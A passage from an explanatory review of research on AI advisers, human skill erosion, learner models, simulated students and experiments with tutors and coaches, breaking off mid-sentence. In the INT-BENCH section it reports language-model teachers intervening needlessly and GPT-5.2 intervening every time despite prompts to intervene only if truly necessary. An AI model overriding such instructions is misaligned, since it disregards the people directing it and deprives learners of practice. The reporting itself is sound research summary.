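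An impatient employer can therefore determine the course of a worker's career. A less patient manager's policy may create a higher skill threshold than the worker would choose, so a worker who starts just above their own threshold may be below the manager's. Caosun and Aral warn that law firms and hospitals could lose their next generation of experts if juniors start using AI before they have learned the fundamentals.

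### When people copy each other

People also decide whether to use AI by watching how well it works for others. In the model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), people work either with AI, for a fixed benefit, or alone, for a benefit equal to their skill. They tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the basic version of the model, a population of experts with a skill of 1 switches to AI only if the benefit of AI is above 1. But once everyone relies on AI, that benefit has to fall to about 0.32 before they switch back.

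The gap exists because the first people to give up AI have almost no skill left. They do badly until they relearn the task, so others have little reason to copy them in the meantime. If people relearn twice as fast, the population switches back at a benefit of 0.49. How fast they forget doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how easily a population becomes dependent on AI.

A temporary increase in AI's benefit can have a lasting effect on how much people rely on it. Lambiotte simulates a population that mostly works without AI and temporarily raises the AI's benefit from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. If people reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, roughly 16 weeks at the higher benefit are enough for most of them to keep relying on it after the benefit returns to 0.6.

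Forgetting doesn't always lead to lock-in. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI to produce similar things. If this penalty is large enough, the population settles on a single mix of AI users and non-users. AI that produces more varied work reduces the penalty, so it can make heavy reliance harder to reverse. Lock-in is also less likely when people stick with their choices for a long time, because those who work without AI stay skilled, but the population can then divide into experts and people with almost no skill.

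### How much depends on the assumptions

All these models assume that skill decays when people rely on AI, so their agreement is not evidence that it does. For example, in the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI replaces effort and so lowers skill, which can reduce overall productivity. But that drop in productivity can't happen if workers almost always return to the highest skill level. Experiments are needed to measure how much skill people actually lose.

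Huang and Vishnoi also assume that anyone who keeps practising will eventually perform perfectly, and so outperform any AI with a skill below 1. This assumption is why Lena can escape and why AI always looks worse in the long run. But many people will never be better than the best AI at some tasks. Under the same delegation equation, someone whose skill could never exceed the AI's would delegate more and more. They would lose independent skill, but with the AI's help they might keep performing better than they ever could alone. Caosun and Aral allow for this, since full automation in their model raises long-run output when α − γ is greater than the worker's potential.

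Another doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing from the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi drop it in a variant where learners who study the AI's output move towards its level of skill. There are still two end states, but the worse one is no longer zero skill. If learning from the AI is as strong as forgetting, a learner who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill. If it is four times as strong, they settle at four-fifths, which is 0.72 for an AI with a skill of 0.9. Dependence might therefore do little damage if the AI is good enough and explains its work. Caosun and Aral don't include this kind of learning, and acknowledge that their results apply only where AI replaces thinking that people would otherwise do.

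The task also stays the same in the main versions of both models. A programmer who stops writing routine code may get better at designing systems or checking an AI's code, and Caosun and Aral accept that these new skills could make up for the lost ones. Huang and Vishnoi treat the delegated tasks as a random share of similar ones, but real trainees choose what to delegate. They may lose less skill than the model predicts if they hand over what they have already mastered and keep the hard cases, or more if they do the opposite.

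The general pattern seems to depend less on the exact equations. Huang and Vishnoi tried other measures of error, random noise in how people judge the AI, two separate skills, an AI that improves over time, and an AI whose output depends on the user's skill. They still found two end states, although much of this evidence comes from simulations. The feedback disappears only in the extreme case where the AI's performance depends entirely on the user.

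Caosun and Aral show that a long-run loss doesn't require their particular formulas either. A small amount of AI use lowers long-run output whenever the resulting loss of skill eventually reduces output by more than the AI raises it today. This general result applies to the long-run loss, but not to the trap or the permanent split between workers.

People who are locked in can still regain their skill by working without AI. If Omar worked entirely alone from time 10, his skill would rise from 0.14 to 0.5 in about 2.7 units of time. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years if k is 0.3. People in these models stay dependent because working alone would make their results worse for a while.

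### What researchers could test

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their model from records of which tasks people delegate and how well they do. The tasks people choose to do alone may be unusually easy, so researchers should also have people do randomly chosen tasks without AI. In a made-up example, a learner's skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over four periods while delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent. The learner starts above the fitted boundary, which is at most 10 percent delegation at a skill of 0.70, so the model predicts that the learner will become dependent on the AI.

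Three predictions follow from the model. The first is that people above the estimated boundary will delegate more and lose skill, while people below it will delegate less and gain skill. The second is that small changes in early reliance will have large effects on people near the boundary. The third is that a better AI will lower the boundary. It would count against the model if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who began equally skilled.

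An experiment could separate this feedback from ordinary forgetting. Researchers could randomly give some trainees AI access a month later than others and then treat everyone the same. If people settle into similar habits regardless of how they started, the two groups' skills should gradually converge. If the feedback is strong, trainees near the boundary between keeping their skills and relying on AI should keep diverging long after the month ends.

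Caosun and Aral propose randomly assigning managers to short-term bonuses or to targets that cover several years. They expect managers with short-term bonuses to have their teams use more AI, and those teams to lose more skill, but only where the AI is near the range that causes long-run losses. A direct test of their main claim would vary how intensively workers use AI and measure every six months how well those workers perform without it.

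So far they have checked their model only against existing experiments on productivity. As a stand-in for β, they used an estimate of how much judgment each job requires. This estimate separated three studies in which AI helped less skilled workers more from two in which it helped skilled workers more. The result supports the distinction between the two channels, but it doesn't show whether skill falls over time.

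### Changing the outcome

Because the starting point matters, the simplest intervention is to let people practise before they get the AI. If Omar worked alone for one unit of time, his skill would reach 0.53. At that level the boundary is about 36 percent, so he could start by delegating 28 percent of his tasks and still go on to master them.

Another option is to make delegation less attractive, for example by adding a step or giving credit for practice. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, subtracting 0.21 from the reward for each delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5. This would put Lena back on the path to mastery, but it wouldn't be enough for Omar. A teacher could also mark down work when they detect that an AI did it. With the penalty that Huang and Vishnoi study, the AI with a skill of 0.8 would still be as tempting as one with a skill of 0.55,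 even if the teacher always detected its work.

They also consider teaching people to cut back on AI use faster when they notice they are outperforming the AI. This lets people reach mastery from more starting points. But it can't help Omar, whose skill never reaches the AI's, so it mainly protects people who are already good at the task.

Caosun and Aral argue that warning people about skill loss won't prevent it, because a decision-maker who foresees the loss may still prefer the early gains. They suggest tying managers' bonuses to how their workers' skills develop over several years, much as some companies pay executives in shares they can't sell immediately. They also recommend regular practice without AI, so that people recover skill faster. Their model represents this by raising a parameter, k, that also makes people forget faster, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better training.

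Their remaining suggestion is to redesign the work so that results depend more on the user's judgment, which raises β. For example, lawyers could write their own analysis before seeing the AI's, or diagnostic software could show several possible diagnoses with its reasoning instead of a single answer. Such designs usually reduce short-term output somewhat, so impatient managers are the least likely to choose them.

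In one set of Lambiotte's simulations, where 70 percent of people used AI at the start, skill held by people who still worked without it did about three times as much to bring the population back from reliance on AI as the same amount of skill held by AI users. This suggests that a hospital that wants to be able to reverse course should also keep some doctors working unaided, rather than rely on the skill its AI users still have.

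## Models of the learner and tests on simulated people

Omar, the trainee in the last section who ended up delegating everything, could have mastered the task with some practice at the right time. To arrange that practice, an adviser would have to detect that his skill was falling, but it can observe only his answers. A learner model lets it estimate his skill from those answers. Designers can also use such a model to simulate trainees, and test an adviser on thousands of them before trying it on real people. These trials are cheap and can't hurt anyone, but their results depend on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

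### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The standard learner model in tutoring software is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It is still the most widely used model of its kind in large systems, according to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course slides. The model assumes that a student either has a skill or doesn't, and it uses four probabilities:

- L is the probability that the student has the skill, which starts at some prior value.
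- S, the slip probability, is the chance that a student with the skill answers wrongly.
- G, the guess probability, is the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly.
- T, the learning probability, is the chance that a student without the skill gains it by working on a problem.

After each answer, the tutor revises L using Bayes' rule:

after a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

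after a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for what the student may have learned from the problem:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose a trainee is learning to read one type of scan, with a 0.3 prior probability of mastery, a slip probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a learning probability of 0.15. One correct answer raises the probability of mastery to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.71. A wrong answer instead lowers it to 0.05, and the learning step raises it to 0.19. Three correct answers in a row raise it to about 0.99, so a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would then move on.

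*Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of these models, points out that students in the standard version never lose a skill. Like the φ-convergent learners described earlier, they can fail to learn but can't forget. *StanBKT* (2026) uses a version with a forgetting probability. If that probability is 0.05, the estimate after the trainee's first correct answer is 0.68 instead of 0.71.

Finding the right forgetting probability is harder. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) observes that researchers usually add forgetting to make a model fit better, without testing whether the data could reveal the true rate. In the model it studies, researchers can recover the rate exactly if they design the practice schedule for that purpose, but ordinary records are not enough.

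Even if students never forget, we can't work out all four probabilities from a class's average scores. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that the model's learning curve depends on only three parameters, so different sets of four probabilities can produce the same curve. Suppose that in one class 30 percent of students have the skill at the start and the others guess correctly 20 percent of the time. In another class, nobody has it at the start, but everyone guesses correctly 41 percent of the time. If the slip and learning probabilities are the same as before, both classes will average 41 percent on the first problem, 48 percent on the second, 55 percent on the third, and so on.

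After one correct answer, however, the model gives a student in the first class a 71 percent chance of having the skill and a student in the second class only 15 percent. To tell the classes apart, we would have to look at individual students' answers, because students in the first class who get one problem right are much more likely to get the next one right.

### What a correct answer means after help

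As the first section showed, a correct answer is no evidence of skill if people without the skill are just as likely to give it. Suppose help gives the trainee a 90 percent chance of answering correctly, whether or not they have the skill. The guess probability is then 0.9, and a correct answer leaves the estimate at 0.3. But the learning step still raises it to about 0.41, since the model assumes that the trainee learns as much from a problem with help as without it. The error is bigger when the tutor has no record of the help. If the trainee gets the answers from a chatbot in another window, the tutor will treat them as unaided, and its estimate of mastery will be close to 1 after three problems.

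Tutoring systems usually deal with this by counting only the first attempt at each problem and scoring a request for help as a wrong answer, according to *KT Learning Lab 1*. This stops students from earning credit for copied answers, but it can underestimate careful students. If the trainee's estimate has reached 0.71 and they ask for a hint only to check their reasoning, it falls to 0.35.

A model used to judge whether help teaches anything has to separate the help's effect on the current answer from its effect on later ones. In *Does help help?*, Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008) tried three ways of analysing data from a program that helps children learn to read. Two of them indicated that help made the children worse. The third used a model related to knowledge tracing, in which help could both support the current attempt and teach something lasting, and showed that help did both.

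Beck and colleagues consider the third method the strongest. Children probably get more help with words they find hard, so a simple comparison can make useful help look harmful. A model can correct for this, but it has to estimate the children's hidden skill, so its results depend on assumptions about how skill produces answers. Randomly deciding who gets help would avoid much of this problem.

### Advice that people stop noticing

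An adviser can also use a learner model to decide when to speak. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model someone who pays less attention to an adviser that keeps telling them what they already know, like a driver whose car warns of a collision every time they pull into their own garage. The adviser can't observe the person's attention directly, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

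Attention is a number θ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the person follows a piece of advice. It changes by a rate η:

- If the person would have been right without the advice, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes one with or without advice, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
- If the person is right and there was no advice, θ stays the same.

In the main simulation η is 0.3, and a person deciding alone is always right in familiar situations but only 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. If they start with full attention and get three unnecessary pieces of advice, their attention falls to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. In an unfamiliar situation, they will then follow the advice 34 percent of the time and decide alone otherwise, so their chance of being right is 54 percent, compared with 100 percent at full attention.

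Steyvers and Mayer compared three policies in one run of 100 decisions, with the situation switching between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 decisions. Under the policy they computed from the POMDP, 91 percent of decisions were correct, compared with 85 percent under constant advice and 77 percent with no advice. In simulations where the situation changed at random, the figures were 86.6, 83.6 and 65.1 percent. When the person was right only 80 percent of the time in familiar situations, careful timing no longer helped, and the best policy was to advise constantly. The person still got only 78 percent of decisions right, because they often ignored the advice, which was never wrong.

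The simulations are about keeping people receptive to advice rather than teaching them. The person's skill never changes in this model. Without the adviser, they would get about 65 percent right whatever policy it had followed, so the skilling effect is always zero.

The best policy might even be a poor way to teach. It provides advice in unfamiliar situations, where a trainee most needs practice, and withholds it in familiar ones, where the person has nothing left to learn. Advice in the model is also always correct, so any loss of attention to it is harmful, whereas people with a fallible adviser sometimes do better to ignore it. Steyvers and Mayer had not yet tested their assumptions about attention on real people.

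### Users who forget

Someone may also make a mistake because they have forgotten something, which calls for a different kind of help. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates users who reason well from faulty memories. Each user looks at an object in one room of a small maze, then has to walk to the matching object at the end of one of two corridors. At every step, the user has a fixed chance of losing a memory of having seen the object.

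Users with perfect memory look once and go straight to the right corridor. Users with a 40 percent chance of forgetting look for longer, and those with a 70 percent chance sometimes turn back to check. Someone who assumed the forgetful users had good memories would think they were behaving irrationally.

An assistant that watches a user's movements can estimate how forgetful they are. On average, the error fell by 90 percent within 45 steps. The assistant could then stay silent, remind the user of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. It received a small penalty for a reminder and a larger one for an instruction. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, remind moderately forgetful ones, and give more direct instructions to those who would soon forget a reminder.

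In this model too, help doesn't change the user's abilities, because their rate of forgetting is fixed. The assistant is also given the maze and the rule by which memories fade, so it only has to estimate one number for each user. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when people forget by this rule, but not how well it would work if they forget differently.

### Language models as teachers and students

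Language models can simulate an entire lesson. Teo and colleagues, who found that AI assistants step in early (see the first section), built INT-BENCH, a test in which one model plays the student and another the teacher. Its 1,500 problems are split equally among debugging code, mathematics and brain teasers. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that solved 43 percent of the problems on its own. The teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

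The student first worked through each problem alone. The teacher, which had the correct solution, then saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send one message. If it sent one, the student continued from that point. In a second version, the teacher saw all of the reasoning and whether the final answer was right before choosing whether and where to step in.

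| | Teacher sees reasoning bit by bit | Teacher knows the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which it intervened | 90% | 54% |
| Average point of intervention | 18% of the way through | 56% of the way through |
| Interventions that turned a right answer wrong | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Net gain in correct answers per 100 interventions | 20 | 30 |

Teachers that didn't know the outcome often helped when there was no need. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98 percent of the problems that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. Gemini 3 Flash was more selective, intervening on only 13 percent of such problems in mathematics. Teachers that knew the outcome almost never interrupted a student who was going to succeed. This partly explains their larger gain per intervention, since nearly all of their messages went to students with an error to fix.

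After a message, the student often didn't need to reason further. When Teo and colleagues made it answer immediately, the net gain per 100 interventions rose from 17 to 24 on debugging problems and fell only slightly, from 30 to 27, on brain teasers. But in mathematics, the student benefited from continuing to reason.

To test whether the help was useful on new problems, the researchers generated 100 problems in each subject, each requiring the same skill as an earlier problem. The student tried them with no background, with a record of its own unaided attempt at the earlier problem, or with a record of the lesson. Neither record made a reliable difference to accuracy compared with no background. With the record of the lesson, accuracy changed by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers.

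### How people taught the same student

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to teach the simulated student, using 30 of the brain teasers. Half saw the student's reasoning bit by bit, and half read all of it first. Those who saw it bit by bit intervened in 74 percent of cases, on average 74 percent of the way through. On the same problems, the language models intervened in 94 percent of cases, 24 percent of the way through. The models revealed the full solution in 14 percent of their messages, compared with 5 percent for people.

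People who had read everything still intervened on 40 percent of the problems the student had solved, while the models never did. These people sometimes praised the student and sometimes pointed out a faulty step that did not affect the answer. A teacher judged only on whether the student gets the current problem right has no reason to do either, though correcting the faulty step might help with the next problem.

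The researchers compared how people and models intervened, not how much the student gained from each, so the comparison doesn't show that people were better teachers. The people were also recruited online, and more than half had no teaching experience. Waiting until a student is three-quarters of the way through a mistaken argument may also be too late.

The models' tendency to intervene quickly seems to persist when the test setup changes. In further debugging trials, GPT-5.2 intervened every time, even when the prompt told it to intervene only if truly necessary or to help the student reason independently. It intervened just as quickly with other simulated students, including another copy of itself. When it received 300 characters at a time instead of 50, it still usually intervened after the first piece.

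### Can a language model learn like a student?

The teachers in INT-BENCH are real AI systems of the kind people use, so the test gives direct evidence of how they behave in this setting. Its evidence about learning is weaker because it depends on the student, whose mistakes are genuine but not always ones a person would make. In one brain teaser, the student reasoned that "brink" doesn't contain the letter i, and a human teacher corrected it.

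The simulated student also doesn't change when it gets help. It reads a record of the earlier lesson along with the new problem, and without that record it would be no more capable than before. By Soderstrom and Bjork's definition of learning, which requires a relatively permanent change, this student can't learn. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may not reproduce people's misconceptions, mental effort or reactions to feedback, and that they tested it on only one new problem immediately after each lesson.

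As with the two classes earlier, simulated and human students can have similar average scores even when their skills change very differently. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) put two language models through 30 courses of tutoring software and added their past answers, marked right or wrong, to each new prompt. The models' error rates fell in much the same way as those of 192 human students, but Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that the models were learning. They suggest that these past answers mainly showed the models where and in what order to enter answers, since the models had already seen more mathematics in training than anyone could do in a lifetime.

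Making a capable model behave like a beginner is also difficult. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "competence paradox". A model that can solve a problem keeps that ability when a prompt tells it to act as a novice, so its mistakes may look like an expert's slips instead of stable misunderstandings. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tries to change the model's knowledge instead of relying on a prompt.

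Comparisons with real students suggest that prompting a model to imitate a student works badly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict what students would write next in online mathematics lessons. When the real student made an error, models given ordinary prompts made the same error at most 3 percent of the time. They also gave too many correct answers. Training smaller models on real lessons raised this rate of matching errors to between 5 and 8 percent. Even a model that had read a summary of the student's behaviour in that same lesson reached only 19 percent.

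A tutor that practises on these simulated students will encounter too few of the misunderstandings it needs to correct. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend testing tutors on real students before schools use them widely.

### Training the simulated student on real people

With enough records of a person's decisions, researchers can build a closer imitation. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to imitate 60 individual students of chess, English writing or mathematics. The researchers first trained a general model on many students' records, then adapted it to each student. In chess, the adapted models chose the same move as the player 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 prompted with a description of the player.

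The better imitation also led to a better-rated tutor. The researchers trained one chess tutor with rewards from their simulated students and another with rewards from GPT-5.4 playing the student. Experts judged the first tutor more accurate and more personal, with better guidance. Designers also use learner models for training in other fields. For example, one drone-racing coach uses a model of pilots' skill and was later tested with people.

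StudentSim's second measure, how well a simulated student responds to guidance, is less convincing. It is the share of mistakes the simulated student corrects after reading a tutor's explanation, and in chess it was 91 percent. But the measure compares the new answer with the correct one, not with what the real person would have done, so a simulated student that accepted every correction would get a perfect score even if the person it imitates often misunderstands explanations. The experts also rated the tutor's advice without testing whether players improved, so the result doesn't establish that the first tutor teaches better.

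Other evidence on simulated users has the same gap. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 real conversations about mathematics or writing documents, and its best simulated users' ratings of AI assistants correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.7. Such users could help a company predict which assistant its customers will like. But learners often prefer help that teaches them less, so designers who rely on these predictions could choose a tutor that teaches less, even if the predictions are accurate.

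Whether a simulation is good enough therefore depends on its purpose. Yuan and colleagues distinguish imitating how a student performs at one moment from imitating how that student changes. The first may be enough to estimate how hard an exam question is, but designers need the second to train a tutor. *ParaStudent* (2025) proposes the more modest use of screening out poor feedback before trying the rest on real students.

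### How a wrong learner model misleads the adviser

A small error in the learner model can make a harmful adviser look ideal. Suppose an adviser can either show the earlier trainee, whose prior is 0.3, the answer to every scan or leave the trainee to work alone. With the answer, the trainee is right 90 percent of the time. The simulated trainee learns with probability 0.15 either way. A real trainee learns with probability 0.15 when working alone, but only 0.03 when shown the answer.

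| | Average score over ten scans | Score alone on the next scan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trainee, answers shown | 90% | 80% |
| Simulated trainee, working alone | 64% | 80% |
| Real trainee, answers shown | 90% | 54% |
| Real trainee, working alone | 64% | 80% |

In the simulation, showing every answer raises the average score by 26 points and does no later harm. It gives the real trainee the same immediate benefit but leaves them 26 points worse at working alone. An adviser that gave more weight to later scores would make the same mistake, because its learner model predicts no later loss.

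Simulating more trainees wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all learn from shown answers at the same wrong rate. Real trainees' scores with the adviser's help wouldn't reveal it either, because those are also 90 percent. The designers could simulate the adviser with several learning probabilities and see whether it still came out ahead. Here its advantage depends on how much people learn from an answer they didn't work out, and the designers would have to test real trainees without the adviser to measure that.

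## Advisers trained to teach, tested on people

Researchers have tested several advisers on people and checked what those people could do on their own. They trained the earliest advisers only to improve people's results, and looked for signs of learning afterwards. In more recent projects, the adviser's objective includes what the person learns.

### Finding one useful tip

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a program that compares people's past decisions with the best possible ones and picks a single tip. They tested it with a game in which the player runs a kitchen that has to serve four burgers. Someone must chop, cook and plate each burger, in that order, and the workers take different numbers of steps to do each job:

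| | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The player decides who does what. The best possible time is 20 steps with all three workers, and 34 if the chef is away.

The researchers first trained a neural network to play the game well. From its play they estimated Q(s, a), the best total reward a player can still get after taking action a in situation s. Each step costs one point, so a higher Q means a faster finish. The program then goes through recorded games and works out what each possible tip would have changed:

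gain from a tip = sum of [Q(s, tip's action) − Q(s, player's action)]

The sum covers every moment in a game when the tip applies, and the program picks the tip with the highest average gain. Suppose the kitchen needs at least 16 more steps after a player has the chef plate a burger, but would have needed only 12 if the chef had done something else. The tip "chef should never plate" then gains 4 steps at that moment. A tip that changes many decisions gains little if none of them matters much. The calculation relies on the approximation that players who follow the tip will face roughly the same situations as before.

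In the harder of two experiments, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and then four rounds without the chef. For those four rounds, the program's tip was to have the server cook twice. This frees the sous-chef for other jobs, though it seems wrong because the server is the slowest cook. By the last round, 19 percent of the people with this tip had found the best strategy, compared with less than 1 percent of those with no tip or a different one. Earlier players most often recommended the tip that the server should cook once, which rules out the best strategy.

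A third tip came from a simpler program that counted how often each action occurs in perfect play. The tip, to have the sous-chef plate twice, was correct, but the people who received it did worse than those with no tip. They didn't know what else to change to make it work. In the easier version of the game, with a full staff, 35 percent of people with the main program's tip found the best strategy, compared with 24 to 29 percent in the other groups.

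People with the main program's tip also learned things it didn't mention. Many had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, which are both part of the best strategy. Players in the other groups rarely discovered the parts of the strategy their own tip left out. These discoveries are better evidence of learning than the scores, because the tip stayed on the screen throughout and the researchers never tested anyone without it. They also didn't test whether players could manage a different kitchen.

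People needed time to accept the advice. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. An earlier version of the study, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), includes comments from players who ignored the tip until they had trouble without it. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some players to follow the tip in the first two rounds without the chef. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, these players still followed it 18 percent more often than players who had only seen it, but they finished just 0.4 steps sooner. Players who were paid and also told that successful players followed the tip finished 0.01 steps sooner. Following the tip evidently did little for players who hadn't worked out how to use it.

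### Advice only when it should help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained an adviser to choose when to give advice. Participants read short descriptions of people awaiting trial and estimated how likely each was to commit a crime or miss their court date if released. After each estimate, the adviser either showed nothing or showed an algorithm's estimate, which the participant could adopt or ignore. Noti and Chen had trained the adviser on 6,250 earlier predictions to show the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be closer to the truth than the participant's.

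In an experiment where 1,096 people each judged 50 cases, this adviser showed its estimate 37 percent of the time. People advised this way made more accurate final estimates than people who always saw the algorithm's estimate, and much more accurate ones than people who never saw it. In a separate group that received advice at random times, people who got it less often were more likely to follow it. This fits the assumption in Steyvers and Mayer's simulations that people pay less attention to constant advice, though it doesn't establish the cause.

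Participants made a first estimate before seeing any advice, so the researchers could also check whether they learned. With selective advice, 62.5 percent of first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with 58 percent with constant advice and 52.5 percent with none. The share rose during the session only with selective advice. But the improvement was weak when measured against what the defendants actually did. Participants never found out what had happened to each defendant, so they could learn mainly by comparing their estimates with those of an imperfect algorithm.

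People who always saw the algorithm's estimate learned one of its weaknesses, which was that it never estimated a risk of zero. People without advice estimated zero 10.5 percent of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. The rate was 11 percent with selective advice but only 2.2 percent with constant advice. This is a small example of mis-skilling, since people learned from the algorithm to give up a useful habit.

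Noti and Chen also tested a hypothetical adviser that knew what each defendant had done and showed the algorithm's estimate exactly when it was closer to the truth than the participant's. This was the only group whose first estimates steadily became more accurate. These participants may have learned more because the advice, in effect, gave them feedback on the real outcomes. If a participant said 50 percent and the adviser showed 30 percent, the defendant must have kept to the terms of release, because otherwise 50 percent would have been closer.

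### Rewarding an adviser for what people learn

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made learning part of the objective. Their participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible. For each question, the adviser could give one of four kinds of help:

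- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as the fact that pilates improves flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that reveals the recommendation and explanation on demand

The researchers gave 142 people varying kinds of help and recorded their answers during practice and on later test questions, which people answered without help. A program then used these records to estimate which kind of help worked best in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, what the person seemed to know, and their "need for cognition", which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. This method is called offline reinforcement learning because the program learned only from existing records.

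The reward for giving a certain kind of help was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is the same for a later test question on the same topic. The parameter λ sets how much learning counts. If someone gets the current question right with help but later gets the test question wrong, the reward is 1 when λ is 0, 0.5 when λ is 0.5, and 0 when λ is 1. The researchers trained one policy for accuracy (λ = 0) and another for learning (λ = 1), and later added a combined one (λ = 0.5).

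In both experiments, which had 316 and 964 participants, the accuracy policy led to more correct answers than always giving a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking got 75 percent of questions right with the policy, while the AI alone got 71 percent right. However, the policy achieved this mostly by hiding the AI's recommendation when it was wrong. It could do so because the researchers had supplied that information, whereas a real adviser can only estimate whether it is mistaken.

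The learning policy did less well. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition scored higher on the final test after using it than after using the accuracy policy. People with a high need for cognition did not, and in the second experiment neither group did. The learning policy also never led to reliably higher test scores than always giving a recommendation and explanation. Its one success may therefore have come from the accuracy policy often withholding information that some people could have learned from.

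### Why learning was harder to improve

Buçinca and colleagues suggest two main reasons for these results. One is that the data contained only a weak signal about learning. The 142 people answered 3,408 practice questions, and each answer immediately showed whether the person had got it right. But they answered only 852 test questions after practice, and someone who had learned nothing could get half of them right by guessing. The program had to use these few noisy results to compare four kinds of help in 64 situations. The reward also counted a correct test answer as learning even if the person already knew it, although the program made some allowance for earlier knowledge.

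The other possible reason is that none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people this task. If so, more data wouldn't solve the problem, because the program could only choose among kinds of help that don't work. The second experiment gives this some support. It compared six policies, including one that chose help at random, and found no reliable overall difference in test scores. With about 80 people per policy in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit but probably not a large one.

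The explanations were also limited to facts about exercise, but the hard part of the task was weighing one consideration against another, such as someone's goals against their medical condition. Similarly, a trainee doctor may learn what each test measures and still not know what to do when two results conflict. People also had little time to learn. In the second experiment, they had five practice questions per topic, down from seven in the first, and typically finished the whole session in about 14 minutes.

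Explanations without recommendations looked the most promising. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from them than from recommendations with explanations. But these people also made more mistakes during practice when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they worked out what it would have recommended and trusted it. Help on demand was of little use to this group, who had pressed the button only 21 percent of the time during data collection, compared with 52 percent for the others.

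Every group in the two experiments had some help from the AI, so the results can show which policy taught more, but not whether people would have learned more by practising alone.

### A coach whose goal differs from the learner's

In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an AI coach for drone racing. They model coaching as a game in which the learner and the coach have different objectives, unlike an assistance game, where both share one reward. The learner wants to fly well now and is happy to accept help, while the coach's objective is for the learner to be able to fly well alone.

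The coach's reward at each moment is called the "value of independence":

value of independence = E[r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the learner would earn from this moment on if the coach stopped helping, δ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose two pilots both earn 0.9 points per step with the coach's help. Alone, the first would earn 0.8 and the second 0.5. With δ = 0.9, each pilot's assisted flying is worth 9 points, but the value of independence is 8 for the first pilot and 5 for the second. A coach that maximised assisted performance would treat them as equally successful.

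The coach helps by mixing the learner's commands with those of an expert AI pilot:

a = λπ* + (1 − λ)a_L

The learner's command is a_L, the expert's is π*, and a is what the drone does. Here λ is the coach's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and is unrelated to the λ in the last formula. Suppose the learner commands a turn of 0.2 when the expert would command 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the drone turns at 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. With λ = 0.75, it turns at 0.65. The coach sets λ many times a second, separately for roll (tilting sideways) and yaw (turning left or right), so it can help with one and leave the other to the learner.

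Wang and colleagues also trained the expert pilot to face each gate and to avoid excessive speed and tilt, because a pilot trained only to race quickly flew in ways that people found hard to follow.

### Teaching the coach with simulated pilots

The researchers trained the coach on simulated pilots, whose skill θ ranges from 0 to 1. Unskilled pilots steer almost at random, and skilled ones usually choose a command close to the expert's. A success can raise a pilot's skill, most often for beginners, but can also lower it. A failure never lowers skill, and it raises skill more often for skilled pilots, who are assumed to learn more from their mistakes.

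Ignoring the chance of losing skill, the probability that a pilot improves is

P(success) × P(improves after success) + P(failure) × P(improves after failure)

Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

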